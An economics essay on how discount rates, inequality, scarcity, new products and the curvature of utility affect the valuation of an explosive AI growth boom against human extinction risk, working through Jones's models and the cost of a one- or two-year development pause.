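According to the American Thoracic Society podcast *How Much Is A Life Worth?*, the US EPA effectively cut the value of a statistical life to zero in January 2026 when assessing air pollution rules. If so, the discount rate no longer affects how the agency values deaths from air pollution.

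### Extinction

Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the world's population does not give the cost of human extinction, because the VSL is estimated from tiny risks. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, calculates that at $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. By the same arithmetic, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, which most people could never pay. There is a milder form of this limit in surveys, where the OECD found that people offer less per unit of risk reduction when the reduction described is larger, although in theory the VSL should not depend on the size of the reduction.

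The planner can measure the error in the simple arithmetic by using the utility function directly. Suppose each year of a person's life is worth six times her annual consumption, and she can eliminate a one-time probability p of dying now by permanently consuming less. She would give up at most a fraction 6p/(1 + 6p) of her consumption.

| Chance of death removed | Largest permanent cut in consumption | What the VSL arithmetic implies |
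|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 6% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 300% |

If a person's value of a statistical life (VSL) is six times her wealth, multiplying it by the risk of death gives nearly the right amount she would pay to avoid a 1% risk. For a 50% risk, it implies that she would pay three times everything she has. The marginal utility of a dollar changes too much over a loss that large for any single price, or any single consumption discount rate, to value it correctly.

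Extinction also removes every later year for everyone, so the loss depends on the whole future path of wellbeing. Jones writes the total wellbeing of a constant population of N people, each with steady wellbeing u(c), as N · u(c)/ρ. Growth can raise u(c) only from 6 to 7 when η is 2, whereas lowering ρ from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the total by ten.

The next table gives the loss from extinction twenty years from now, in years of the whole population's consumption today. The last column includes only people alive today, assuming each would otherwise live another forty years.

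| ρ | No growth, all generations | 10% growth, all generations | 10% growth, people alive today only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,881 | 6,860 | 135 |
| 1% | 491 | 572 | 103 |
| 2% | 201 | 234 | 77 |

At ρ = 1%, 10% growth makes the loss from extinction about a sixth larger than it would be with no growth, but cuts the present value of a fixed sum lost in year twenty by 98%. Raising growth to 30% would add almost nothing to the loss from extinction, because wellbeing is already near its ceiling at 10%. With η = 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, and growth of 10% a year forever would triple the loss from extinction to about 1,470 years of consumption.

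Lowering the rate of pure time preference, ρ, from 2% to 0.1% multiplies the loss from extinction by 29 if the planner counts all generations. If the planner counts only people alive today, the same change less than doubles the loss, because they have only a few decades left to lose. If the planner counts all generations and sets ρ to zero, the loss is infinite because the sum never stops growing, but even a small yearly chance that some other disaster will end humanity makes it finite.

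Population growth works like a lower ρ. If the population grows by 0.5% a year, a ρ of 1% gives the same total as a ρ of 0.5% with a constant population. Jones's baseline in the 2025 paper leaves out future generations, though he shows where they would enter the equation. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, he values the life a 40-year-old would have left after ten years at about 120 years of consumption. He adds that the figure would be higher if AI made people richer.

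Freeman and Groom think standard discounting is the wrong tool for irreversible outcomes such as extinction and lock-in. They suggest real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open until more is known. A pause could have this kind of value because people can still build the technology later, whereas the decision to build it cannot be undone if it leads to extinction.

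## When does average growth overstate the case for discounting?

The growth term in the Ramsey rule describes one typical consumer, who gets richer at the average rate. In an AI boom, average growth could be a poor guide to how useful a dollar will be, because most of the gains might go to a few people or into new data centres, and some of the things people want might not become more plentiful.

### A boom for one person in ten

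Suppose everyone consumes the same amount today. Over the next twenty years, consumption grows by 10% a year for a tenth of people and not at all for everyone else. That tenth ends up consuming 7.4 times as much as today, and average consumption rises by a factor of 1.64, or 2.5% a year. With ρ = 1% and η = 2, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 5.9%, so a $1 trillion loss in year twenty is worth $305 billion today.

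If everyone bears an equal share of that loss, 5.9% is far too high, because nine people in ten will need a dollar as much as they do now. The planner has to average what a dollar is worth to each person:

1. To someone in the lucky tenth, a dollar is worth 1/7.4², or 0.018, of what it is worth today.
2. To everyone else, it is worth the same as today.
3. The average is 0.1 × 0.018 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.902.
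4. Pure time preference multiplies this by 0.819, which gives a discount factor of 0.738 and a rate of 1.5% a year.

The loss is therefore worth $738 billion today. A bigger boom makes the error much larger. If the lucky tenth have growth of 30% instead of 10%, average growth rises to 18.6% and the Ramsey rate to 38.2%, but the correct rate for an equally shared loss stays at 1.5%.

In the 10% case, the right rate depends heavily on who bears the loss:

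| Who bears the $1 trillion loss in year 20 | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| The lucky tenth only | 21% | $15 billion |
| Everyone, in proportion to consumption | 3.9% | $456 billion |
| Everyone, equally per head | 1.5% | $738 billion |
| Only those who gained nothing | 1% | $819 billion |

Postponing a boom also sacrifices less wellbeing when its gains are unequal. Suppose a pause kept everyone's consumption at today's level in year twenty, so the world lost one year of the boom's gains. If those gains would have gone to the lucky tenth, the lost wellbeing is equivalent to 26 days of today's consumption per person. If everyone would have shared them equally, it is equivalent to nearly four months.

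### How economists adjust for inequality

Emmerling, Groom and Wettingfeld (2017), in *Discounting and the Representative Median Agent*, proposed replacing average consumption in the Ramsey rule with the equally distributed equivalent, the amount that would produce the same total wellbeing as the actual distribution if everyone consumed it. In the 10% example, this amount rises by only 9.5% over the twenty years, or 0.45% a year, which gives a discount rate of 1.9%. This rate is a little above 1.5% because it is based on the value of a dollar to someone at the equivalent level, whereas most of an equally shared loss falls on people who have gained nothing.

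They also offer a shortcut for incomes that follow a log-normal distribution, the lopsided bell shape that fits most countries reasonably well:

r = ρ + ηg + η²(g_median − g)

Here g_median is the growth of the median income. With η = 1, the rule reduces to ρ plus median growth. Between 1984 and 2014, average incomes in the United States grew by 1% a year, while the median household's grew by 0.3%. Over the two decades before the study, rising inequality lowered the appropriate discount rate for Britain and the United States by about 0.25 percentage points if η is 1 and by a full point if η is 2. The shortcut fails when a boom is very lopsided. It gives −3.9% in the 10% example, because when a tenth of the population leaps ahead, the resulting distribution is far from log-normal.

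When η is constant, inequality changes the discount rate only if the relative gaps between rich and poor widen or narrow. Gollier's *Discounting, Inequality and Economic Convergence* showed that permanent differences in relative income drop out. If everyone's consumption doubles, for example, the value of a dollar falls by the same proportion for rich and poor. Narrowing gaps raise the rate. Emmerling's *Discounting and intragenerational equity* (2018) estimated that the global rate should be about twice what the standard Ramsey rule gives, because poorer countries are likely to catch up.

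AI could help poor countries catch up, in which case the Ramsey rate based on average growth would be too low. Suppose half the world consumes a tenth as much as the other half and catches up completely in twenty years, while the rich half's consumption stays the same. Average growth is 3% a year and the Ramsey rate is 7%, but the right rate for an equally shared loss is 20.6%.

In most recent models, inequality rises, at least in the early years. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wage inequality widens while firms adopt AI. Workers whom AI replaces lose, while those who both build and use it gain twice. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), income from AI services is projected to be more concentrated than income from either capital or skills. If AI still needs scarce human thinking, inequality rises at first and then returns towards its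 earlier level. In a much darker scenario, growth speeds up but an ever larger share of output goes to the AI systems. If human consumption stayed flat while output grew explosively, the discount rate for human losses would be just ρ, or 1%.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) defines "Ghost GDP" as the gap between the growth of output and the growth of income weighted by how much its recipients spend. The gap opens when the gains go to capital and AI instead of workers. Falling prices would narrow it if firms compete hard enough to pass on their lower costs and people spend much of their money on things that AI makes cheaper. An analyst should therefore forecast what ordinary households will be able to buy, which headline GDP alone does not measure.

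### Could governments spread the gains?

A defender of the ordinary rate can reply that governments could tax the winners. If the government shared the gains equally, everyone would consume the average, and the Ramsey rule would be exactly right. The table shows the discount rate for a loss that everyone shares equally, after the government transfers part of the lucky tenth's gains to everyone else. A 90% transfer makes everyone's consumption equal.

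| Share of the gains passed on | Rate if the winners' growth is 10% | Rate if the winners' growth is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 33.0% |
| 90% | 5.9% | 38.2% |

In the 30% case, passing on even a tenth of the gains would leave everyone else more than five times as rich as today, so the discount rate would rise to 18.5%. In the 10% case, the same policy would raise their consumption by only 7%. Modest redistribution restores much of the argument for heavy discounting in the 30% case but little of it in the 10% case.

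The reply works only if the transfers happen. The possibility of a tax does not make a dollar less useful to people who never receive the money. The gains would also have to reach people in countries that own little of the AI industry, and no national tax system can guarantee that. An analyst who is unsure about redistribution should average the discount factors with and without it, just as with uncertain growth. If the winners' consumption grows at 30% and there are even odds of equal sharing or no sharing, the loss has a present value of about $369 billion, and the effective discount rate is 5%.

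### When output races ahead of consumption

Even if a boom benefits everyone, their consumption may take time to rise because someone has to build the chips, power plants and robots first. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, models this process in *GATE* (2025). Investment in computing makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the model, growth during the transition is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

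The accompanying paper, also called *GATE* (2025), models a planner who divides output at each date between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner maximizes the discounted wellbeing of one representative household. With the standard settings, the planner immediately puts about 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Much of the money comes out of ordinary investment, so consumption doesn't have to fall by the full amount, but the AI produces little at first.

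A few months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model starts by investing 24% of world output in AI. The share falls to about 15% if investors are unsure how far automation can go and firms capture only part of the value of their research. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. With everything that slows growth in the model included, such as workers being unable to change jobs, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider the standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027 far too high to be plausible. Epoch AI advises against treating any of the model's numbers as precise predictions.

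To see how the discount rate changes when consumption lags behind output, suppose output grows by 10% a year, but the share of it that people consume falls from 75% to 50% over ten years and then recovers over the next ten.

| | Growth of consumption | r with η = 2 | $1 trillion at the end of the period, valued today | The same without a lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | 5.9% | 12.9% | $276 billion | $122 billion |
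| Years 11 to 20 | 14.1% | 29.1% | $15 billion | $15 billion |

The lag more than doubles the value of preventing a loss in year ten but doesn't change the value of preventing one in year twenty. People invest to consume more later, so a planner who lowers the discount rate for the building phase has to raise it when consumption catches up. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), consumption does catch up, since both output and consumption grow without limit within a finite time.

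GATE's users can change η, and a higher η makes the planner less willing to sacrifice consumption now for more later. Growth in the model therefore depends partly on the same parameter that an analyst would use to discount. Someone who takes a growth path that the model produced with η = 1 and discounts it with η = 2 is using one value of η to choose investment and another to value the consumption that results. The model also has only one household, so it cannot show who gains.

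### What AI does not multiply

AI may make some goods much more plentiful than others. It could greatly increase the supply of software and manufactured goods, for example, without adding any coastline. As people get more of the plentiful goods, they will give up more of them for the scarce ones, so the relative price of the scarce goods rises.

Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson brought this into the climate debate in *An Even Sterner Review* (2007). They did not strongly object to Stern's discounting assumptions, but they argued that economists must also account for changes in relative prices. An analyst who values a lost forest at today's price and then applies a discount rate based on growth leaves out the rise in what people would pay for it.

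The size of the price rise depends on how readily people accept other goods in place of the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the supply of the scarce good is fixed and consumption as a whole grows at g, its price relative to the basket as a whole rises by g/σ a year. The planner can therefore value the loss at today's price and discount it at

ρ + (η − 1/σ)g

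This is the same formula as for the value of a life, with 1/σ in place of the income elasticity. At 10% growth and η = 2, the rate is 16% if people substitute easily (σ = 2), 11% if σ is 1, and 1% if σ is 0.5. If the supply of the scarce good also shrinks by 1% a year, the 1% rate falls to −1%, so a loss in twenty years counts for more than the same loss now.

Scarcity also limits growth in consumption as a whole. Suppose people now spend a tenth of their money on things whose supply is fixed, and σ is 0.5. If everything else grows by 30% a year for twenty years, people have 403 times as much of it. But the consumption basket as a whole rises only 9.8-fold, and it could never rise more than tenfold. Growth in the basket is 11.4% a year, and three different discount rates apply:

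- Losses of the goods that AI multiplies have a rate of 61%.
- A sum of money that keeps its purchasing power over the whole basket has a rate of 23.8%. A $1 trillion loss of this kind is worth $8.6 billion today.
- Losses of the scarce things themselves have a rate of 1%.

The example uses a σ of 0.5 for illustration, and a higher σ would weaken the result considerably. Market prices of scarce things do not settle the matter either, because much of what people would most want to protect, such as a stable climate or wild places, has no price.

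### New products

AI could also change what people can buy. Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, described how this affects discounting in a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He imagined a society whose only consumption good is the horse. More horses make its people better off, but only up to a limit. A middle-class American today is probably better off than that, so no number of horses would compensate her for losing everything else.

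In his view, better inflation statistics cannot solve this problem. Statisticians could count a bigger loaf of bread as more bread, but they cannot convert a smartphone into horses if no number of horses would make up for not having one.

In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption over a range of products, and wellbeing depends on how much they consume of each. Doubling the number of products and total consumption together leaves people equally keen for another dollar. If the range of products grows at n a year, the Ramsey rule becomes

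r = ρ + η(g − n)

Only products that do something new count towards n. Allowing for new products can explain why real interest rates are lower than the ordinary Ramsey rule predicts. If ρ = 1%, η = 2 and growth is 2%, an interest rate of 2.5% implies that the range of products grows by 1.25% a year. An economist who ignored new products would conclude from the same data that η is only 0.75.

At ordinary growth rates, that mistake would be harmless, since both versions give 2.5%. In a boom, the right rate depends on whether new products arrive faster too:

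| Growth of the product range when consumption grows by 10% | Consumption discount rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged at 1.25% | 18.5% |
| Rises in proportion to consumption growth, to 6.25% | 8.5% |
| Keeps up fully, at 10% | 1% |

An AI that mainly makes existing goods cheaper would produce something like the top row. One that also does research might produce the middle row. The bottom row requires the number of genuinely different products to rise tenfold whenever spending does, which seems unlikely even with very capable AI.

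Other evidence supports this idea but does not measure n in a boom. In the model in *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon 2019), growth in the number of product groups makes future dollars more useful, so people save more and the safe interest rate falls. Jaravel (2017) found that American companies aim new products more at high-income households, whose inflation was 0.65 percentage points a year lower. If new AI products also went mainly to the rich, rich people's dollars would keep more of their value, while the discount rate for losses to everyone else would depend mostly on how much those people shared in growth.

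New products also increase the wellbeing lost to a pause. In Trammell's model, an η of 2 puts a ceiling on wellbeing, but the ceiling rises with the range of products, so growth can improve lives indefinitely. In the abstract of his later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell adds that standard models exaggerate how much growth will shift people from consumption to other goods. Safety could be one of those goods. If so, the money value of a life would rise more slowly in a boom, but the discount rate on money would also be lower, and the planner would still discount the wellbeing of being alive at ρ.

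### One number, three jobs

The standard model uses the same η for aversion to risk, to inequality between contemporaries and to uneven consumption over time. Trammell points out that a single η does not fit how people treat both risk and time. They accept much lower returns on bonds than on shares, which suggests a high aversion to risk. But they save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests a low aversion to uneven consumption over time.

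Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed a way to separate the two. In a simple version with only two dates, the planner works as follows:

1. The planner replaces the uncertain future with the certain level of consumption that would be just as good, using a measure of risk aversion.
2. The planner then weighs that certain level against consumption today, using a separate measure of aversion to uneven consumption over time.

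The example again assumes even odds of 2% or 30% growth for thirty years, with ρ = 1%. The table gives the discount rate for a fixed sum lost in year thirty.

| Aversion to risk | Aversion to uneven consumption over time | Effective discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 21.3% |

A planner with risk aversion of 2 values the gamble as much as a certain 3.6-fold rise in consumption, while one with risk aversion of 1 values it as much as a certain 122-fold rise. In the second case, a planner who strongly dislikes giving to richer people discounts heavily. The 3.0% in the third row is the rate that would apply if slow growth were certain. A cautious planner values the fixed sum mainly as insurance against the boom never coming.

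If Trammell is right about how people behave, the third row best matches their preferences, and the case for heavy discounting is much weaker than in the standard model. But he prefers to explain the same behaviour through new products, with a single high η. In a boom that brought few new products, his explanation would imply a high discount rate.

Separating inequality aversion from aversion to uneven consumption over time has a similar effect. Emmerling and colleagues give a version of their rule in which the equally distributed equivalent depends on inequality aversion alone. For the boom that benefits one person in ten, if aversion to uneven consumption over time is 2, the discount rate is 5.9% when the planner doesn't mind inequality between contemporaries, 3.0% when inequality aversion is 1, and 1.9% when it is 2. Nesje and Piacquadio go further in *Discounting and Inequality*, a set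 of slides from 2025, and treat discounting and inequality as separate modules that a planner can choose independently.

### How far can anyone trust an estimate of η?

Emmerling and colleagues report that experiments with students put η between 0.8 and 2. Progressive income taxes and international aid imply values between 0.4 and 1.5, and broader reviews give a range of 1 to 2. The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Insurance choices reflect attitudes to risk, and tax schedules what governments will do about inequality, which also depends on who votes and how easily people avoid tax. Neither is direct evidence on how much weight a planner should give to a richer generation.

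Some official estimates use an η chosen to match an interest rate. According to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 calibration combined a ρ of 0.20% with an η of 1.24 to produce a near-term rate of 2%. At 10% growth, the same values give a discount rate of 12.6%, although the agency chose them for an economy without explosive growth.

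Nobody has observed whole societies at the consumption levels a boom would bring, and the standard utility function rests on the assumption that η never changes. Suppose η is 2 until people are twice as rich as now, but takes a different value beyond that. The table shows the value today of preventing a $1 trillion loss in twenty years, with ρ = 1%.

| η once people are more than twice as rich | 10% growth | 30% growth |
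|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $15 billion | $5 million |
| 3 | $4 billion | $25,000 |

All three versions imply the same choices until people's consumption has doubled, so we could not tell them apart with better data from today's economy. At 10% growth, they differ by a factor of about fourteen, which is large but still workable for an analyst. At 30%, they differ by a factor of about 40,000. An analyst who forecasts explosive growth should therefore present the value of a distant money loss as a range and check whether the case for or against a pause holds at both ends.

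## Which rates do models that weigh AI growth against extinction use?

Economists who weigh an AI boom against human extinction usually don't use a consumption discount rate. They choose ρ and η, add up everyone's wellbeing with and without AI, and compare the totals. Growth then affects the answer only through the utility function. Their rates of time preference run from slightly below zero, once they count births, to 5% a year, but η and the value of being alive usually affect the result more.

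### How long to run a dangerous machine

In *The AI Dilemma*, the best-known of these analyses, Jones (2024) asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The utility function above and the figures below come from an earlier working-paper version.

In the simplest version, society runs an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a small chance p of killing everyone. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If people survive, they consume the new, higher amount forever. The planner decides when to stop as follows:

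1. If N people each get wellbeing u(c) forever, the total is N · u(c)/ρ.
2. Another year of AI brings a chance p of losing that total. Measured in years of consumption, the expected loss is p · v(c) · N/ρ, where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.
3. Another year of AI also raises consumption by a fraction g at every later date, which is worth g · N/ρ.
4. N/ρ appears on both sides and cancels. The planner should keep the AI running as long as v(c) is below g/p.

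The rate of time preference, ρ, doesn't affect the decision because extinction would take away every future year and growth would improve every future year, so ρ scales the loss and the gain by the same factor. Planners with a ρ of 0.1% and 5% would therefore stop on the same day.

With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk (g/p) is 10. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption to the average American today, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten.

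| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility (η = 1), the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people keep accepting extinction risk until they are 55 times richer. By then they have accepted a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With η = 2, the value of a year of life rises almost in proportion to consumption, and people stop after a 57% gain in consumption.

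Faster growth widens this gap. If the AI raised consumption by 30% a year instead of 10%, the planner with log utility would run it for 80 years and accept a 55% risk of extinction. The planner with η = 2 would run it for five years and accept a risk of just under 5%, only slightly more than with 10% growth.

The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% a year, g/p falls to 5, below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever η is. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up", and nobody knows the true risk to within a factor of two. He also points out that poorer people should be more willing to take the risk. With η = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, anyone who consumes less than about 86% of the American average would want to run the AI for at least a while, which includes most of the world's population.

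### A single gamble

Jones's fuller model includes time, births and deaths. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. If society adopts the AI, growth jumps to 10% permanently, but with probability p everyone dies at the moment of adoption. Here time preference does not cancel out, because the gains from growth build up gradually.

Write b for the birth rate and m for the death rate, and set today's consumption to 1. When η is above 1, total wellbeing per person alive today is

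U = ū/(ρ − b + m) − 1/[(η − 1)(ρ − b + m + (η − 1)g)]

Births lower the discount rate because they add people whose wellbeing counts, and deaths raise it because they remove people. Jones sets the rate of pure time preference minus the birth rate (ρ − b) at 1% and the death rate (m) at 1%, so the net discount rate on wellbeing is 2%. A planner who cares only about people already alive could use the same numbers by setting ρ at 1% and leaving out births.

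The formula shows where growth goes. Its first part is the value of living at the ceiling of wellbeing forever, and growth does not appear in it. The second part is the amount by which people fall short of that ceiling, and growth makes this shortfall shrink faster. With η = 2 and ū = 7, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Without AI, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 350 − 25. That makes 325 years of today's consumption.
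2. With AI and 10% growth, it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or 350 − 8.3. That makes about 342 years.
3. The planner accepts the gamble if (1 − p) × 342 is more than 325, so the highest tolerable risk is 4.9%.

A boom that multiplies consumption by 7.4 in twenty years thus adds only about 5% to the value of the future. The table gives the highest tolerable risk for other cases. In the columns for lower mortality, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

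| η | 10% growth | Immediate singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Immediate singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When η is 2, even infinite consumption tomorrow would justify only a 7.1% risk of extinction, because wellbeing would rise only from 6 to its ceiling of 7, and ordinary growth would eventually have delivered most of that gain. If η is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses an η above 1.

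Halving the death rate makes the planner accept a much higher risk of extinction, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra dollars do. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk. With η = 2, longer lives raise the tolerable risk from 4.9% to 29%, while moving from 10% growth to infinite growth raises it only to 7.1%. This planner therefore cares more about whether AI would cure diseases than about whether growth would be fast or explosive.

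### Caring more about the future

Jones lowered ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% to test whether a planner who discounts wellbeing less is more cautious about extinction. A negative rate makes sense only for a planner who counts future births. Adding the death rate brings the net rate to 0.55% a year, or 0.05% if AI halves mortality. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for an immediate singularity.

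| η | Same deaths, ρ − b = 1% | Same deaths, ρ − b = −0.45% | Half the deaths, ρ − b = 1% | Half the deaths, ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

If AI raises only consumption, a planner who discounts the future less accepts less extinction risk. Lower discounting makes the ordinary future that extinction would destroy more valuable, while the boom still cannot raise wellbeing above its ceiling. As the net discount rate approaches zero, so does the risk the planner accepts.

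If AI halves mortality, less discounting instead raises the extinction risk that a planner will accept. The birth rate stays the same in the model, so halving mortality permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. A planner who barely discounts gives the extra people so much weight that they will accept a 91% chance of extinction to get them.

This figure depends heavily on treating a larger population as a gain. Jones shows that it does not need permanently faster population growth. In his example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles once, and a planner with no time preference would still accept a 50% chance of extinction. But someone who counts only the people alive now, or who cares about average rather than total wellbeing, has no reason to accept either gamble on these grounds.

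### The price of waiting one year

Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. He adds that society might do better to wait until it can lower the risk of extinction. Tom Houlden and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have since modelled that choice. Jones's formula is enough to estimate roughly how much society would lose by waiting a short time.

Suppose society adopts the AI one year later than it could have done, and consumption grows at the ordinary 2% in the meantime. The extinction risk arises at adoption, so it also comes a year later. With η = 2, 10% growth after adoption and a net discount rate of 2%:

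1. If the AI is certain to be safe, adopting it now makes the future worth 341.67 years of today's consumption per person.
2. Waiting gives people one ordinary year, worth 5.95, followed by a boom that starts from a slightly higher level, worth 335.06 when seen from today. The total is 341.01.
3. The delay therefore costs 0.65 of a year's consumption, or about eight months. For the average American in Jones's figures, that is about $26,000.
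4. Divided by the 341.67 years at stake, the cost is 0.19%.

A planner would therefore break even on a one-year delay that removed an extinction risk of 0.19%, or about 1 in 520. The table shows how this break-even risk changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost of one year, in years of today's consumption | Break-even for one year | Break-even for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2, 10% growth, net rate 2% | 0.65 | 0.19 points | 0.38 points |
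| The same, with 30% growth | 0.86 | 0.25 points | 0.48 points |
| The same, with log utility | 3.96 | 0.72 points | 1.43 points |
| The same as the first row, with half the deaths | 2.95 | 0.64 points | 1.27 points |
| The same as the first row, with a net rate of 1% | 0.72 | 0.10 points | 0.20 points |
| The same as the first row, with a net rate of 5% | 0.52 | 0.39 points | 0.75 points |

Tripling the speed of the boom raises the loss from delay by only a third. Switching to log utility raises it much more, because a one-year delay leaves people about 8% poorer at every later date, and under log utility an 8% loss hurts rich people as much as poor people. Dividing that 8% by the 2% net rate gives a total loss of about four years of consumption.

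Moving the net discount rate from 1% to 5%, a wider gap than the one between Stern and Nordhaus on ρ, raises the break-even risk reduction for a year of waiting from 0.10 to 0.39 percentage points. The rate matters because the losses from waiting come mostly in the next few decades, while extinction would also remove everything after that. If η is 2 and AI does not lengthen lives, a planner with any of these rates would accept a year of waiting that reliably removed half a percentage point of risk.

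The figures in the table apply when the delay eliminates a small risk. If the risk is larger, a smaller cut is enough, because everyone gets another safe year before facing the remaining risk. With a 5% initial risk, the required cut under the first row's assumptions is 0.10 percentage points. At about 10%, the delay would be worthwhile even if it did nothing for safety. But at that level the same planner would rather not adopt the AI at all, since the risk is double the 4.9% the planner would tolerate.

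Requests for delay from inside the industry are about this long. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports his argument that this could allow a year or two for testing and for research on how to understand and control AI systems. To be worthwhile, a two-year delay would have to lower extinction risk by 0.38 points under the first row's assumptions, and by 1.3 to 1.4 points with log utility or longer lives. Amodei wants a slower pace rather than a standstill, so people would keep some of the gains in the meantime and a smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

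Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk, so it is unclear whether extra time would lower it by that much. In one plan that Gan simulates, a developer delays for at most a year and puts all its computing power into safety research during that time. It then develops AI at its original pace and uses the spare computing power it gained during the delay for more safety research. The chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 8% under this plan, against 75% at full speed. These numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is much more worried than most researchers. Even if the real reduction were a hundred times smaller, at about 0.7 percentage points, it would be enough to justify a year's delay in most rows of the table.

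The calculation leaves out several things that could increase the losses from waiting. It assumes that a pause would delay the boom without weakening it, and that nothing else would go wrong in the meantime. It also assumes that everyone consumes the average amount, although the poorest would lose the most from a delay if they shared in the gains, and would lose nothing if they did not.

### Spending on safety instead

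Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. In the model, people give up some consumption for about ten years, then face a one-time risk of extinction, which is lower the more they have spent.

In the January 2025 draft, Jones multiplied future wellbeing by 0.99 for each year of waiting, which is a ρ of about 1%, and set η at 2. He held the value of a life at $10 million, gave no weight to future generations and left out any gain from a boom, so that his estimate would be cautious. A simple version of the rule multiplies three numbers:

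- how much the risk falls, in percentage terms, when spending rises by 1% (he takes at least 0.01%)
- the size of the risk (1%)
- the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption (180)

The product is 0.018, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP. In the full model, Jones assumed that spending could remove up to half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy was then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, and in a third of them it was zero because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. Assuming that future generations have the same total number of people as the present one raised the average to 18.4%.

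In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give an exact figure for these sums but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He compares them with the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. The comparison is better evidence that people will make large sacrifices than that they should, since Jones concedes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

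Spending 8.1% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 0.8 of a year's output, somewhat more than the 0.65 of a year's consumption lost to a one-year delay when η = 2. Anyone who accepts Jones's case for spending should therefore not rule out a short pause on cost alone. The choice between spending and a pause depends on which reduces the risk more.

Replacing the 0.99 factor with 0.95, for a ρ of about 5%, lowers the best spending share in Jones's equation only modestly, from 15.8% to 11.4%. Time preference has little effect because the value of life is based on what people pay for safety now, which already reflects any impatience about their own later years. The factor discounts only the ten years until the danger arrives.

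Discounting those ten years at 21%, the Ramsey rate for 10% growth, while keeping the value of a life at $10 million would reduce optimal safety spending in the same equation to zero.

### A tolerable risk of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner use the widest range for ρ of any of these studies, calculating results for 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5% a year, with 3% as their baseline. They let ρ stand for several things, including impatience, short-sightedness, the fear of death and views about fairness between generations. It can also include population growth, which lowers the rate, and dangers unrelated to AI, such as asteroids, which raise it.

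They tried values of η from 0.7 to 2 and preferred 1.5, which they describe as a realistic degree of risk aversion for ordinary people. They included values of 1 or less because the decision to deploy such AI may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who seem exceptionally willing to take risks. A low η approximates a world in which those people choose for everyone.

The table gives some of their results for a boom that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. In the last column, AI is instead certain to cause extinction, but only after a delay.

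| ρ | Tolerable risk of immediate extinction, η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | Shortest acceptable delay before certain extinction, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.001% | 118 years |

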